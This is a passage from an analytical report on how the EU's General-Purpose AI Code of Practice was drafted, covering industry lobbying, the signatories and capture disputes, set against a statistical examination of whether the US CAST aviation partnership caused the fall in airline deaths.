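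A campaigner who read such minutes could learn that providers disliked a measure, but not which provider had objected. This anonymity probably made the companies franker, but it also made it harder for outsiders to check whether a company was telling the drafters one thing and the public another.

National representatives also met separately with the chairs. With the third draft, the chairs announced plans for extra workshops with civil society and companies that build on others' models, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025). By then the AI Office was about to hold its fourth round of workshops with providers.

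Some contact took place outside the official meetings. Peukert published his own log, Goethe University Frankfurt's *List of meetings held by Professor Peukert*, with dates, organisations and subjects.

### The case for joint drafting

Supporters of this design argue, first, that officials did not know enough to write the Code alone. Article 55 requires evaluations that reflect the state of the art, and the companies that build the most capable models have much of the practical experience of testing them. European standards might normally have filled in the details, but CADE's *EU GPAI Code of Practice drafting sparks disagreements* reported that these would not be final until 2026. The think tank interface therefore describes the Code as a bridge, and as more or less a manual for compliance.

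This is a strong reason to consult providers but a weaker reason to meet them separately, since a company can explain a technical problem in writing. Defenders of separate meetings can reply that conversation lets the drafters ask follow-up questions. If a provider claims that a proposed test would take six months, a chair can ask which part takes so long and whether a shorter version would catch most of the same problems.

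The second argument is that a provider that wanted a softer duty had to persuade independent experts, and its competitors and critics could read the next draft. In the first draft, which the European Commission published, the chairs wrote that "we strive to make this process as transparent and accessible to stakeholders as possible" and asked for constructive criticism. Public drafts are an advantage over CAST, where outsiders may see the final plan but cannot follow how the members' confidential discussions changed it.

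Joint drafting also gave civil society a place, although the Act guaranteed one to neither civil society nor the companies. Article 56, as reproduced in MediaLaws' *The GPAI Code of Practice, a long journey not over yet*, requires the AI Office and the AI Board to aim for codes that take account of everyone with an interest, including the people affected. The AI Office could perhaps have met that aim with a survey, but it opened the working groups to every eligible organisation.

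This process gave public-interest groups information and a voice, but not the enforcement power they would have under the tripartism that Ayres and Braithwaite recommend. An organisation with enough staff could still follow the drafting of the whole text. Partnership on AI's *Shaping the EU AI Act's Code of Practice* describes how the non-profit joined the plenary sessions, contributed to all four working groups and commented on several drafts. Its account is favourable, but large technology companies founded Partnership on AI, so it is not the best evidence of how the process treated those companies' critics.

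The last argument is that companies are more likely to follow rules they have helped to test. A provider can point out that a duty is unworkable, or would create a lot of paperwork without improving safety, before it becomes an official expectation. The AI Office built this idea into its original plan, in which providers would say at the closing plenary whether they expected to use the Code. Virkkunen appealed to the same idea when she praised the text as "co-designed".

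The number of signatures gives this argument some support. But the Commission also offered signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty, so a company might sign a code it had not helped write. Signing also shows only that a company intends to comply. The better test is whether signatories keep their promises when doing so becomes expensive, and the AI Office has had full powers to check this only since August 2026.

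Brando Benifei and Michael McNamara, who chair the European Parliament's working group on the Act, welcomed the finished text as timely and practical, according to CADE's *European Parliament working group welcomes GPAI Code of Practice finalisation*. The text missed its legal deadline, but companies had it before their duties began.

### Who signed and who refused

The largest companies had months of access to the drafters, but this had not committed them to signing the Code. A day after publication, Meta and Google had not decided whether to sign and OpenAI was still studying the text, according to Agence Europe's *Following publication of code of practice on AI models*. Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reported that 26 companies had signed by 1 August, including Google and OpenAI. Meta had already announced that it would not sign.

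The European Commission's list of September 2026 gives these positions:

| Position | Companies |
|---|---|
| Signed the whole Code | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM, Mistral AI, Cohere, Aleph Alpha, Black Forest Labs, ServiceNow, WRITER, Bria AI, Pleias, LINAGORA, Fastweb, Almawave, Domyn, Dweve, Open Hippo, AI Studio Delta |
| Signed the safety and security chapter only | xAI |
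| Publicly refused in 2025 and still absent | Meta |

The list of signatories is shorter than it was in August 2025, and the Commission doesn't explain why on its page. Signatories are allowed to withdraw, but a company could also have dropped off the list because it closed or merged.

The safety chapter concerns only the few companies with the most capable models, so the total number of signatories matters less than it seems to. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI have all accepted that chapter. Meta is the most prominent company that has not. The Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek have not signed either, though this does not prove that they considered and rejected the Code.

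Meta's objections began during the drafting. In *Coded for Privileged Access*, Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, quotes a confidential Meta paper from early 2025. In that paper, Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach" and a significant threat to AI innovation in the EU. These complaints concerned an earlier text, so they explain Meta's general attitude better than its final decision.

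The Commission doesn't give xAI's reasons. Because the Code is divided into separate chapters, the company could accept the one on safety and security and leave the others. That chapter is by far the longest, and 16 of the 18 commitments in the third draft dealt with safety and security. This suggests that xAI's main objections were to the rules on transparency or copyright.

### What a refusal shows about bargaining power

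Meta took part in the drafting and objected, then refused to sign the final text. Its refusal is some evidence against the harshest view of the process, that the drafters simply wrote what the largest companies wanted, because in that case Meta would presumably have signed.

A provider could refuse the Code and stay in the European market, though it would have extra work and probably face more questions from the AI Office. The drafters knew that a company would have a reason to refuse if it expected the Code's commitments to be a greater burden than this.

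One refusal does little harm to the Code. If Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic had refused together, the AI Office would have had to argue with each of them separately about what the Act requires. The Commission could have written common rules itself, the official fallback if the Code was not ready or not good enough. But it would have had very little time left, and would have needed the technical knowledge it had turned to outsiders for.

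The providers' bargaining power came mostly from the possibility that several would refuse to sign. A company didn't have to threaten this openly, because the drafters could see that a code without major signatories would fail. They may have softened some commitments to prevent that. The list of signatories is not enough to tell whether they did, because providers would sign after either a wise compromise or an unnecessary concession.

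### How the process differed from CAST's

| | CAST | The Code |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Choose measures that will prevent accidents | Explain how providers can meet duties already in law |
| Evidence | Official accident reports and, later, pooled flight data | Consultation answers, comments on drafts and talks with providers |
| Decision rule | Consensus among the members | The chairs write, then the Commission and the AI Board judge the result |
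| Who must carry it out | The members, including the FAA | The providers that sign |

The difference in purpose affects which arguments succeed. On CAST, a member can oppose a measure by showing that it would not have prevented the accidents under study. In the Code's working groups, participants could argue about safety, but also about what the Act requires and how much work a company can reasonably do. On the last two questions, a provider and a campaign group might agree on all the facts and still want the Code worded differently.

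The evidence was also much thinner. CAST's first teams started from detailed reports by outside investigators. In its call, the AI Office invited opinions and supporting material but did not ask providers to pool their test results or incident records. If a company said a safety test was impractical, the chairs could use their own expertise or ask its competitors, who might also have preferred to avoid the test.

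On paper, industry had less control over the Code than it has over CAST's measures, because a provider could not veto a sentence in the Code the way an airline association can withhold its agreement from a CAST measure. Participants were asked to look for common ground, and the call mentioned reaching consensus, but it left the drafting to the chairs. The chairs had participants' ratings of each measure, but the call set no formula for using them, so the chairs had more freedom than a CAST team, which has to rank proposals by score.

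Another difference is that CAST's plans set work for both the FAA and airlines, while almost all the work under the Code falls on providers. A campaign group could ask for a demanding test without having to pay for it, but a provider had to consider the expense. A provider could also spend months shaping the Code and then decline to sign it, whereas a CAST member finds it awkward to drop a measure it has agreed to.

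## The dispute over company influence on the Code

On 30 April 2025, while the chairs were working on the final text, two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, accused large technology companies of having weakened the Code. The companies had been complaining that too many outsiders had influence over the Code and that the drafts required more than the AI Act did.

### What the investigators found

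The two groups interviewed people who had taken part in the drafting, some of them anonymously, and read confidential papers that companies had sent to EU governments. Most of the people they quote came from civil society, so their account of the meetings comes largely from those who felt excluded. The lobby papers are firmer evidence because the companies wrote them.

The investigators counted nearly 400 organisations that the AI Office had approved. The Office invited just over 30 of them to the separate workshops for model providers. Fifteen of those invited were US companies, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and OpenAI.

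The other 350 or so had only the large online meetings, where participants could not unmute themselves or write comments. They submitted questions beforehand through a polling tool, other participants voted on them, and the AI Office normally took the top ten. Sources told the investigators that the office sometimes avoided controversial questions. Participants might also have to apply for a speaking slot on a document before they had seen it.

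Campaigners struggled to find out who else was taking part in drafting the Code. The European Writers' Council asked for a full list of individual participants and didn't get one, so its secretary general wrote down the names she saw on screen and looked them up afterwards to find allies. Someone later used EU transparency law to request the names of the academics and other experts involved, and the request was published on AsktheEU.

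The missing minutes matter more than the limits on speaking. According to the investigators' sources, the AI Office never distributed the minutes it had promised from the provider workshops. Without them, outsiders could not learn what the companies had objected to and respond before the next draft.

Civil society groups had long asked for a workshop of their own and got one only after the third draft. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, a group that defends freedom of expression, said officials told the groups at the workshop that only minor changes were still possible.

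*Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025) reports that the Commission denied that technology companies had more access than others. That denial is hard to reconcile with the Commission's own announcements of the provider workshops, unless it meant that everyone had the same chance to comment on the drafts. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain offered a better defence when he told the investigators that the arrangement could be seen as a compromise, in which the AI Office included civil society and gave providers direct access.

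In an open letter to Virkkunen at the Commission, civil society organisations objected that the third draft made it voluntary to take measures against child sexual abuse material, privacy violations and other abuses of fundamental rights. They also thought it left too much of the assessment to companies that build on other firms' models. Eight current and former members of the European Parliament wrote to her of their "great concern". The European Writers' Council complained to her privately about a "rushed procedure". In its public statement, *EWC raises concerns of the Code of Practice procedures* (2025), it called the process flawed and favourable to the industry.

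Reporters Without Borders walked out of the drafting process. Others stayed because they feared the text would get even weaker without them, though one representative worried that staying helped to legitimise it.

### The consultants and the Ombudsman

To support the drafting, the AI Office had hired the French consultancy Wavestone, the Italian consultancy Intellera and the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank. Insiders told the investigators that these organisations prepared meetings, handled communications and reviewed or summarised participants' written comments.

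The summaries raise the most concern, because the unpaid chairs had hundreds of submissions to get through in a few weeks and might not have noticed if a summary left out an awkward objection. But the investigators give no example of this, and the organisations did not write the Code.

All three had ties to companies that the Code would cover. Wavestone was helping French companies adopt Microsoft's AI assistant and won a Microsoft partner award at the end of 2024, when it was already working for the AI Office. Intellera belongs to Accenture, which calls itself a key partner of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. CEPS's corporate members include Google, Meta, Microsoft, Apple and Amazon's cloud business. Corporate members pay between €15,000 and €30,000 a year and get some input into its research priorities.

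Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management whom the investigators consulted, said such ties do not automatically create a conflict of interest and that the Commission has wide discretion in hiring. He still thought the ties could be a political problem. He saw the important question as whether the three had declared their ties, and whether the Commission had accepted or checked what they declared. The Commission had asked bidders to disclose conflicts, but it did not answer the investigators before they published. Wavestone would not describe its tasks, and the other two did not reply.

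In June 2025 the two groups took a complaint about Wavestone and Intellera to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who handles complaints about EU institutions. They claimed that the Commission had failed to respond to their concerns, according to Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025). As Kroet reported, they argued that the Commission should have rejected any consultancy with a vested commercial interest, and the Ombudsman's office had already warned in a 2020 case about giving policy contracts to firms with a stake in the market concerned.

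The outcome of the complaint is unclear. In 2026 Anjinho described three ongoing inquiries into AI, none about the consultants, according to The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role*. She may have rejected the complaint or settled it another way, so it is not evidence for either side.

### The companies' case against the drafts

Google told the Commission in January 2025 that other participants "heavily outweighed" model developers. It was right about the numbers, since providers made up only about one in twelve of the approved organisations. But participants did not vote on the text, so numbers mattered less than the chance to persuade 13 experts. In *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, a paper for the German finance ministry, Google also described the working groups as "led by members of civil society". That was an exaggeration, because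 most of the chairs were academics and the AI Office had picked them all.

The complaint about the Act's limits was stronger. Germany's federal lobbying register contains several of the companies' papers. Lobbyregister's *Erarbeitung von Sicherheitsstandards für KI-Modelle und Sicherstellung von internationaler Harmonisierung* (2025) shows that Google sent the digital ministry a joint paper by several unnamed providers on 25 February 2025. In this paper, *Position Paper on v2 of the draft GPAI Code*, the companies made some objections that a neutral reader might well accept:

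- signatories would have to repeat their evaluations every six months, even if the model had not changed;
- they would have to promise to follow AI Office templates that did not exist yet;
- they would have to disclose where they stored their models, which could help an attacker.

In *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, Microsoft objected to committing a set percentage of engineering hours to risk assessment. It thought this would lock in current methods when better tools might do the same work in less time.

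Some of the companies' other requests are harder to defend. In the joint paper, they asked to delete the measures for protecting stored models, arguing that the law already protects intellectual property, though legal protection does little to stop a determined thief. They wanted to stop outside evaluators from publishing results. They also proposed replacing the description of tests and test results with "a general statement explaining any testing". Under Article 53, providers must document how they tested a model, so the companies were arguably asking for less than the Act requires.

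Two requests bear directly on the comparison with aviation. The joint paper called for removing a duty to share tools and best practices for assessing risk, because of worries about intellectual property and competition. In April, in *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, Microsoft asked the drafters to drop near-miss reporting. In aviation, ASIAS exists largely to collect information on such events.

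In an open letter, twelve European digital trade associations called the third draft of the Code "encouraging" but "still insufficient", according to Agence Europe's *Several European digital lobbies warn of administrative burden*.

The US government also opposed the Code, and its mission to the EU sent the Commission a letter saying so (Euronews, 2025). Corporate Europe Observatory, citing Bloomberg, says the letter called the Code excessively burdensome and pressed the EU to pause the AI Act. In February the Trump administration had threatened tariffs against governments that tax or fine US technology companies.

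This pressure makes the accusation of capture harder to assess. Under the strict definition, capture requires the regulated industry itself to steer the regulator. If the Commission softened the Code because it feared tariffs, the public might have lost just as much, but it would be capture only if the companies had enlisted their government's help. The investigators say the companies did, though the letter alone does not show this.

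The Commission made some concessions in public. In February 2025, after criticism from Meta and Google, Virkkunen promised that the Code would not create "any extra burden". The final text contains a similar promise, to help providers meet their duties "without creating new ones, extending existing ones, or imposing additional burdens", as quoted in Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI*. So the companies got the principle they wanted, although the chairs had always accepted that the Act set the limits of their work.

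### Four provisions from the second draft to the final Code

The Code's published drafts can be used to test company influence more directly. The table tracks three provisions that companies wanted to weaken and one duty that became stricter.

| Provision | Second draft, December 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final Code, July 2025 | Who had asked for change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large-scale illegal discrimination | On the list of systemic risks that signatories must assess | Moved to a list of other risks for possible consideration | Still off the mandatory list | Google, Microsoft and the joint paper wanted it off the list |
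| Copyright checks on other parties' datasets | Reasonable efforts to assess copyright compliance, including checks before signing a contract | Reasonable efforts to learn whether the data came from web crawlers that obey opt-outs | No separate commitment | Microsoft and the joint paper wanted it deleted; Google wanted "reasonable efforts" |
| External evaluation of the riskiest models | Required in some cases, with deep access to the model | Required before and after release | Required, with exceptions for models similar to ones already found safe and for companies that cannot find a qualified evaluator | Google, Microsoft and the joint paper wanted it to be optional |
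| Search for systemic risks not on the mandatory list | Optional | Required if the risk is reasonably foreseeable and specific to the model's advanced capabilities | Required, through a set process that covers risks to fundamental rights | Civil society groups and members of the European Parliament wanted firmer duties on fundamental rights |

**Discrimination.** Corporate Europe Observatory found that Google and Microsoft had asked for this change in identical words, and concluded that the two competitors had coordinated their positions. The joint paper probably explains the match, since it contains the same request and the companies describe it as their "shared feedback". Microsoft's February paper also has a passage on technical documentation that is almost identical to one in the joint paper. So the companies did coordinate, and they disclosed this to the officials who received the joint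 paper, though they left their names off it.

In the joint paper, the companies also wrote that the chairs themselves had used an open question on the feedback form to suggest removing discrimination. The investigators do not mention this. If it is true, the chairs had doubts before they read these papers. That doesn't clear the companies entirely, because providers had been talking to the chairs since October 2024 and may have caused those doubts.

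In February the companies called discrimination "contextual and/or heavily influenced by system-level deployment decisions", meaning that the harm depends more on the product built around a model than on the model itself. In April Microsoft used the same words about harmful manipulation and asked the drafters to make that risk optional too. They refused, and the final Code keeps manipulation on its mandatory list. The argument had succeeded for discrimination but failed for manipulation, which suggests that the drafters were judging requests individually, at least on this subject.

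The companies' success is clearest on copyright. The investigators slightly overstate the first step, from due diligence to "reasonable efforts", because the second draft already used the latter phrase, as Slaughter and May's *Copyright and the third draft of the EU GPAI Code* shows. But the duty did shrink. The second draft required a company buying a dataset to look into whether the seller had complied with copyright law. The third required it only to ask how the seller's web crawlers had behaved, and the final Code has no such measure.

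The copyright chair and vice-chair presented the third draft as a "simplified and clearer form" of the earlier ones (*Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025)). COMMUNIA (2025), which campaigns for wider public access to knowledge, thought the third draft had also lost useful transparency. In its view, the second draft had at least met some of copyright holders' needs for information about how companies respected their opt-outs, and the third met them less well. One participant who worked on AI governance told the investigators that industry's resistance to external evaluation was "nothing compared to" its resistance on copyright.

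Companies also fought hard against external evaluation. In the joint paper, they called giving outside evaluators access to a model's inner workings a "red line" and wanted to limit them to the interface that ordinary customers use. Microsoft had a decent legal argument against compulsory outside tests, because a recital (an explanatory passage) in the AI Act allows providers to choose internal or external testing as appropriate. The drafters kept the requirement anyway. A signatory can avoid it under the exceptions, but it cannot just decide that its own staff are good enough.

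Bitkom, the German digital industry association, criticised the final Code for tightening the duty of "open-ended risk identification", under which companies must keep looking for risks that aren't on any list. The civil society groups had wanted firmer protection of fundamental rights, though the evidence doesn't show that they asked for this mechanism.

The stricter search for risks partly makes up for the change on discrimination. A signatory that finds its model poses a systemic risk of discrimination must deal with it, even though the mandatory list no longer names that risk. But the company makes the first judgement on whether the risk is systemic. Van der Geest had objected to the same feature of the third draft, which let providers decide what was foreseeable.

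### What the changes can prove

The table shows that companies asked for certain changes and that some of them followed. It can't show why. The change on discrimination would look the same on the page under at least three explanations:

1. The companies persuaded the drafters. Discrimination by a recruitment tool, for instance, depends on how an employer uses it, and the model's developer may have no good way to measure that in advance.
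2. The law left the drafters little choice. The Act limits systemic risk to risks specific to the most capable models, and a much weaker model can also discriminate. Campaigners have a legal answer to this, because the Act's definition also mentions harm to fundamental rights.
3. The drafters gave way because they needed the companies' signatures.

Only the third explanation would support a charge of capture. Telling the explanations apart would require a record of the discussions that includes the drafters' reasons for each change. The lack of minutes therefore also makes the process harder to defend, because minutes might have shown that the companies won on the merits.

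The investigators measured weakening from the second draft, but that draft was a proposal, and parts of it may have gone further than the Act allowed. The strict test is whether the final Code falls short of Articles 53 and 55, since a deleted measure may have been a good idea that the law did not require.

Four provisions are also a small sample. The joint paper alone contains dozens of requests, and a proper study would count how many succeeded and do the same for the requests of campaigners and copyright holders. Even then, the timing of changes could mislead. The chairs warned in *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) that they might not yet have got to the passages that were unchanged.

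The drafters have some independent support. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, thought the second draft had reduced both overreach and "under-reach", which suggested to him that the feedback process was working reasonably well (Brundage, in *Feedback on the Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*). He also thought the schedule was "insane" for the chairs. His judgement predates the third draft, where most of the disputed changes first appeared.

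### The last weeks before publication

For more than three months after comments on the third draft closed in March 2025, critics had no new text to read and answer.

On 30 June, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) alleged in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that the Commission had given a few leading US companies bilateral meetings and exclusive access to the Code's latest draft. If true, this would be worse than the provider workshops, because a company that has seen the current wording can propose exact amendments, and nobody else can point out what those amendments would do.

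Paul Nemitz had retired that year as a principal adviser at the Commission, so he may have had good sources. Amin Oueslati works on the AI Act at The Future Society, a non-profit. But they were writing an opinion article in favour of a strong Code, and they did not name the companies or say how they knew.

The lobbying continued after March. Lobbyregister's *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)* (2025) lists two more papers that Microsoft sent to the German economy ministry, on 6 and 23 June. The entry covers the AI Act as a whole, so the papers may not have been about the Code, and nothing in it indicates that Microsoft had seen an unpublished draft.

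Nemitz and Oueslati plausibly explained why the Commission might give such access. They argued that some people in the EU had come to measure the Code's success by how many large companies signed it, so a threat not to sign gave a company influence. Similarly, a civil society representative had told the investigators in April that the drafters would not give companies everything, "but enough to get them to sign".

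They wanted the Commission to stand firm against the companies' threat not to sign, since it could adopt the Code without their signatures and make it the official measure of compliance. The Commission could have done this in June 2025. The EU has since removed the Commission's power to give a code general validity, so it would find it harder to counter a threat to refuse the next version this way.

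They also warned against taking complaints about unworkable rules at face value. They wrote that Google once claimed it could not handle requests under the EU's right to erasure, and that it now removes hundreds of thousands of items a year in response to them. Drafters can fairly ask for evidence, then, when a company calls a test impossible. Some of these complaints may still be true, and a duty to repeat identical tests every six months could waste effort even if every provider can manage it.

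Industry reactions to the final text were mixed. The Business Software Alliance's *BSA Reaction to EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) welcomed improvements that made it "more flexible and therefore workable". Google said the text came closer to supporting Europe's economic goals, but when it signed it still complained about departures from EU copyright law, according to Agence Europe's *Google and xAI announce they will adhere to AI Code of Practice*. Because the Commission may revise the Code later, companies have a reason to keep complaining even after a good result, so these statements are weaker evidence of company influence than the text itself.

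### A possible gap between the Code and the Act

A narrower dispute comes closer to meeting the strict test of capture. The AI Act requires providers to keep up-to-date information about the energy they use to develop a model. A member of the European Parliament complained to the European Ombudsman that the Code exempts providers from this requirement in some circumstances, and the Ombudsman opened an inquiry on 19 February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies between guidelines on AI Act*. The Ombudsman has asked the Commission to clarify the matter (European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*).

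Here the benchmark is a duty set by the legislature, so the comparison doesn't depend on how ambitious an early draft should have been. Providers also made a matching request in the joint paper of February 2025. They said that several of the energy reporting duties went beyond the Act and lacked agreed methods, and they asked to report in broad bands wherever there was no standard way to measure.

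If the exemption conflicts with the Act, critics will have shown that the Code moved below the Act's requirements in a direction companies had asked for. They would still need evidence that the companies' lobbying caused the change. The drafters may have concluded on their own that some providers could not get reliable figures, for example when they train a model on rented computers.

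## Whether the partnership caused the fall in airline deaths

Critics of the Code can show that companies got changes they had asked for, but not that lobbying caused those changes. Similarly, supporters of CAST can show that US airline deaths fell sharply in the years after it began work, but not that CAST caused the fall. The FAA says that fatality risk fell by 83 per cent from 1998 to 2008. Some leniency by inspectors might be worth accepting if CAST caused most of that reduction, but it is much harder to justify if other things did.

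### Two ways to measure safety

The Gore commission's goal was to cut the fatal accident rate by 80 per cent. This rate is the number of accidents with at least one death divided by the number of flights. Fatality risk also depends on how many people died.

In an invented example, airlines make 10 million flights in each of two decades and have four fatal accidents in each. In the first decade everybody aboard the four aircraft dies. In the second, one person in ten aboard each aircraft dies. The fatal accident rate is 0.4 per million flights in both decades, so it has not improved at all. One simple way to measure fatality risk is to add up the share of people killed in each accident:

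**first decade: 4 × 1 = 4; second decade: 4 × 0.1 = 0.4**

On this measure, flying has become 90 per cent safer.

The number of fatal accidents and the number of deaths can move in opposite directions. Worldwide, fatal accidents fell from 10 in 2024 to four in 2025, but deaths rose from 296 to 387, according to *Our latest Safety Report spotlights aviation’s progress and its most urgent challenge*, from ICAO, the UN's aviation agency.

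The US government changed its measure of airline safety just as the ten-year deadline passed. In fiscal 2007 the fatal accident rate, averaged over three years, was 0.022 per 100,000 departures, against a target of 0.010. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Performance Report* describes this as a 57 per cent drop and acknowledges that the department missed its target. It also introduces a new measure, deaths per 100 million people on board, because the old one counted an accident that killed one person the same as one that killed hundreds. That is a sound reason, but the change also retired the measure whose target the department had just missed.

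### Where the 83 per cent comes from

Published figures for the improvement differ slightly. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Percentage of Performance Targets Met or Not Met* gives a drop of 63 per cent, and Occupational Health & Safety's *Fatal Airplane Crashes Drop 65 Percent* (2007) gives 65 per cent.

| Fall | What fell | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57% | Fatal accidents per departure | 1997 to fiscal 2007 | U.S. Department of Transportation |
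| 63% | "Accidents" | Ten years to 2007 | U.S. Department of Transportation |
| About 65% | Fatal accident rate | September 1997 to September 2007 | Occupational Health & Safety |
| 73% | Fatality risk, as estimated by CAST's own team | To autumn 2007 | AeroSafety World |
| 83% | Fatality risk | 1998 to 2008 | FAA |
| 95% | Deaths per 100 million passengers | 20 years to 2018 | FAA |

The first three figures use the measure in CAST's original goal, and all of them fall short of 80 per cent. The 83 per cent figure measures something else, so it is not evidence that CAST met that goal.

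The FAA also doesn't give the baseline for the 83 per cent figure or say who calculated it. The figure can't be a direct comparison of deaths in 1998 and 2008, because airlines had one death in 1998 and three in 2008, according to the NTSB's *Accidents, Fatalities, and Rates, 1989 through 2008*. It must be based on averages over longer periods or a model of the underlying risk.

The 83 per cent figure most likely came from CAST's measurement team, because the team had already estimated a 73 per cent cut in fatality risk. Its original baseline covered 1987 to 1996 and included accidents that destroyed an aircraft without killing anyone. But the 73 per cent counted only the risk removed by CAST's own measures, whereas the FAA credits the 83 per cent to "CAST's work, along with new aircraft, regulations, and other activities". Either the 83 per cent was calculated differently, or it is the same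 kind of estimate and the FAA gives CAST less of the credit.

The wording dates back to at least April 2016, when the same sentence appeared in a document hosted by NHTSA, the US road safety agency (NHTSA, 2016). That document also says the airline safety record is "due in part" to voluntary measures, but the FAA has never said how large that part is. People who credit CAST with the whole 83 per cent are claiming more than this wording supports.

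### Why a few accidents leave a wide margin

Fatal airline accidents in the United States are so rare that luck has a large effect on the annual count. Statisticians usually model such events with the Poisson distribution, which describes how many will occur in a period if they happen independently at a constant average rate. If the average is λ, the chance of exactly *k* accidents is:

**P(k) = e^(−λ) × λ^k ÷ k!**

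Suppose the true average is two fatal accidents a year and never changes. About one year in seven will have none, and about one in seven will have four or more. Someone who compared a year of each kind would wrongly conclude that safety had changed dramatically.

For any count, the same model gives a range of underlying rates that fit reasonably well. The table shows these ranges for the NTSB's counts, leaving out the four hijacked flights of September 2001, as the NTSB does when it calculates rates.

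| Period | Fatal accidents | Departures | Rate per million departures | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1994–96 | 12 | 24.9 million | 0.48 | 0.25 to 0.84 |
| 2005–07 | 6 | 32.8 million | 0.18 | 0.07 to 0.40 |
| 1989–96 | 38 | 64.4 million | 0.59 | 0.42 to 0.81 |
| 1998–2008 | 20 | 120.2 million | 0.17 | 0.10 to 0.26 |

The 12 accidents in 1994–96, for example, are consistent with a true average of 6.2 to 21 accidents per three-year period. Dividing those two bounds by the 24.9 million departures gives the interval for the accident rate.

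Comparing the two three-year periods suggests a 62 per cent fall, but the interval runs from an 88 per cent fall to a rise of about 10 per cent, so three years on each side are too few to establish that flying became safer. The longer periods are enough to establish it, because they show a fall of 72 per cent, with an interval from roughly 50 to 84 per cent.

The size of the fall also depends on the starting year. There were 11 fatal accidents in 1989, the most of any year in the series. If the first period begins in 1991 instead, the fall shrinks from 72 to 61 per cent.

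### The timing of the fall

In the NTSB's figures, most of the improvement came before airlines adopted CAST's measures, which suggests the measures didn't cause most of it. The fatal accident rate was already down to 0.18 per million departures in 1998–2000, and it was only slightly lower, at 0.16, in 2001–08. In 1998–2000 CAST's teams were mostly still studying old crashes. The rule on terrain-warning equipment dates from March 2000, and the plan for approach and landing from May 2001.

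The Transportation Department's figures are more favorable to CAST. Its three-year average was 0.037 fatal accidents per 100,000 departures in 2001 and fell to 0.017 by 2005, when members were carrying out many of the measures. The department also counts six fatal accidents a year in 1994–96, while the NTSB's table has four, probably because the department included scheduled flights by small commuter aircraft, which the NTSB then listed separately. If so, large airlines improved before CAST could have done much, and some of the later improvement was on smaller aircraft.

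There were only six accidents in 1998–2000, so neither version of the timing is conclusive. Still, the timing makes it hard to believe that CAST caused nearly all of the fall in deaths.

### The other explanations

A rule change that took effect almost exactly when CAST began could have caused some of the fall in deaths. Since 20 March 1997, scheduled passenger aircraft with 10 or more seats have had to follow the rules for large airlines, according to a note in NTSB's *Accidents, Fatalities, and Rates, 1992 through 2011*. If commuter flights account for the gap between the two counts for 1994–96, about a third of the fatal accidents in the department's starting figure involved flights that largely came under these stricter rules in 1997. The change also makes figures from before and after 1997 harder to compare, because the NTSB's airline figures cover more small aircraft afterwards.

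Better equipment may also explain part of the fall. Terrain-warning systems were due partly to CAST and partly to the investigators and the rule, as described earlier. Collision-avoidance systems, which tell a crew how to steer clear of another aircraft, were compulsory on large US airliners by the mid-1990s, so CAST was not responsible for introducing them.

Newer aircraft also crash less. Airbus' *Fatal Accidents* puts the fatal accident rate of the latest generation of airliners at 0.04 per million flights in 2025, about a third of the previous generation's. Airbus sells these aircraft, so it has an interest in the comparison. The design probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because richer airlines with better training may own more of the newer aircraft. Even so, airlines would have replaced old aircraft without CAST, for reasons such as fuel costs.

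These causes can't always be separated from the partnership. In its plan on loss of control, CAST asked manufacturers to build new aircraft that resist being flown outside safe limits. If an airline bought one to save fuel and that feature later prevented a crash, CAST's request, the manufacturer's work and the price of fuel could all have contributed.

Better training has the same problem. CAST recommended some of it, airlines and unions developed some themselves, and regulators required some.

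### The decline in the rest of the world

Flying was becoming safer long before 1997, and in countries that had nothing like CAST. Flight Safety Foundation reports estimates of the risk that a passenger anywhere in the world would die on a flight:

| Decade | Risk of death per boarding | Fall from the previous decade |
|---|---|---|
| 1968–77 | 1 in 350,000 | |
| 1978–87 | 1 in 750,000 | 53% |
| 1988–97 | 1 in 1.3 million | 42% |
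| 1998–2007 | 1 in 2.7 million | 52% |
| 2008–17 | 1 in 7.9 million | 66% |

So the risk roughly halved every ten years, and the decade in which CAST started was fairly ordinary by this standard.

At the 1989–96 rate, US airlines would have had about 71 fatal accidents in 1998–2008. If the US rate had fallen only as much as the world's, by 52 per cent, they would have had about 34. They actually had 20. On these rough assumptions, the worldwide trend accounts for 37 of the 51 accidents avoided, and factors specific to the United States, including CAST, account for the other 14.

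This estimate could easily be too high or too low. The world figures measure deaths per passenger, while the US figures measure accidents per flight. A true US average of 31 could also produce a count of 20 by chance, and in that case CAST would account for very little of the fall.

On the other side, the world is a poor control group because it includes the United States and other countries copied CAST. China committed to 27 of the safety enhancements, and more than 12,000 pilots in the Americas received training based on CAST's work. If those measures prevented crashes abroad, the calculation understates CAST's effect by treating that success as part of the background trend.

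The United States was also safer to begin with, which makes a faster fall more impressive. Its rate for 1998–2008 works out at one fatal accident in six million departures. The world average was one in 3.5 million flights in 2012–16 and one in 5.6 million in 2021–25, according to IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association. The world average has therefore only recently come close to the US rate of two decades ago. Wealth, infrastructure and a strong regulator must explain some of the US lead, which predates CAST.

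### Matching a measure to a type of accident

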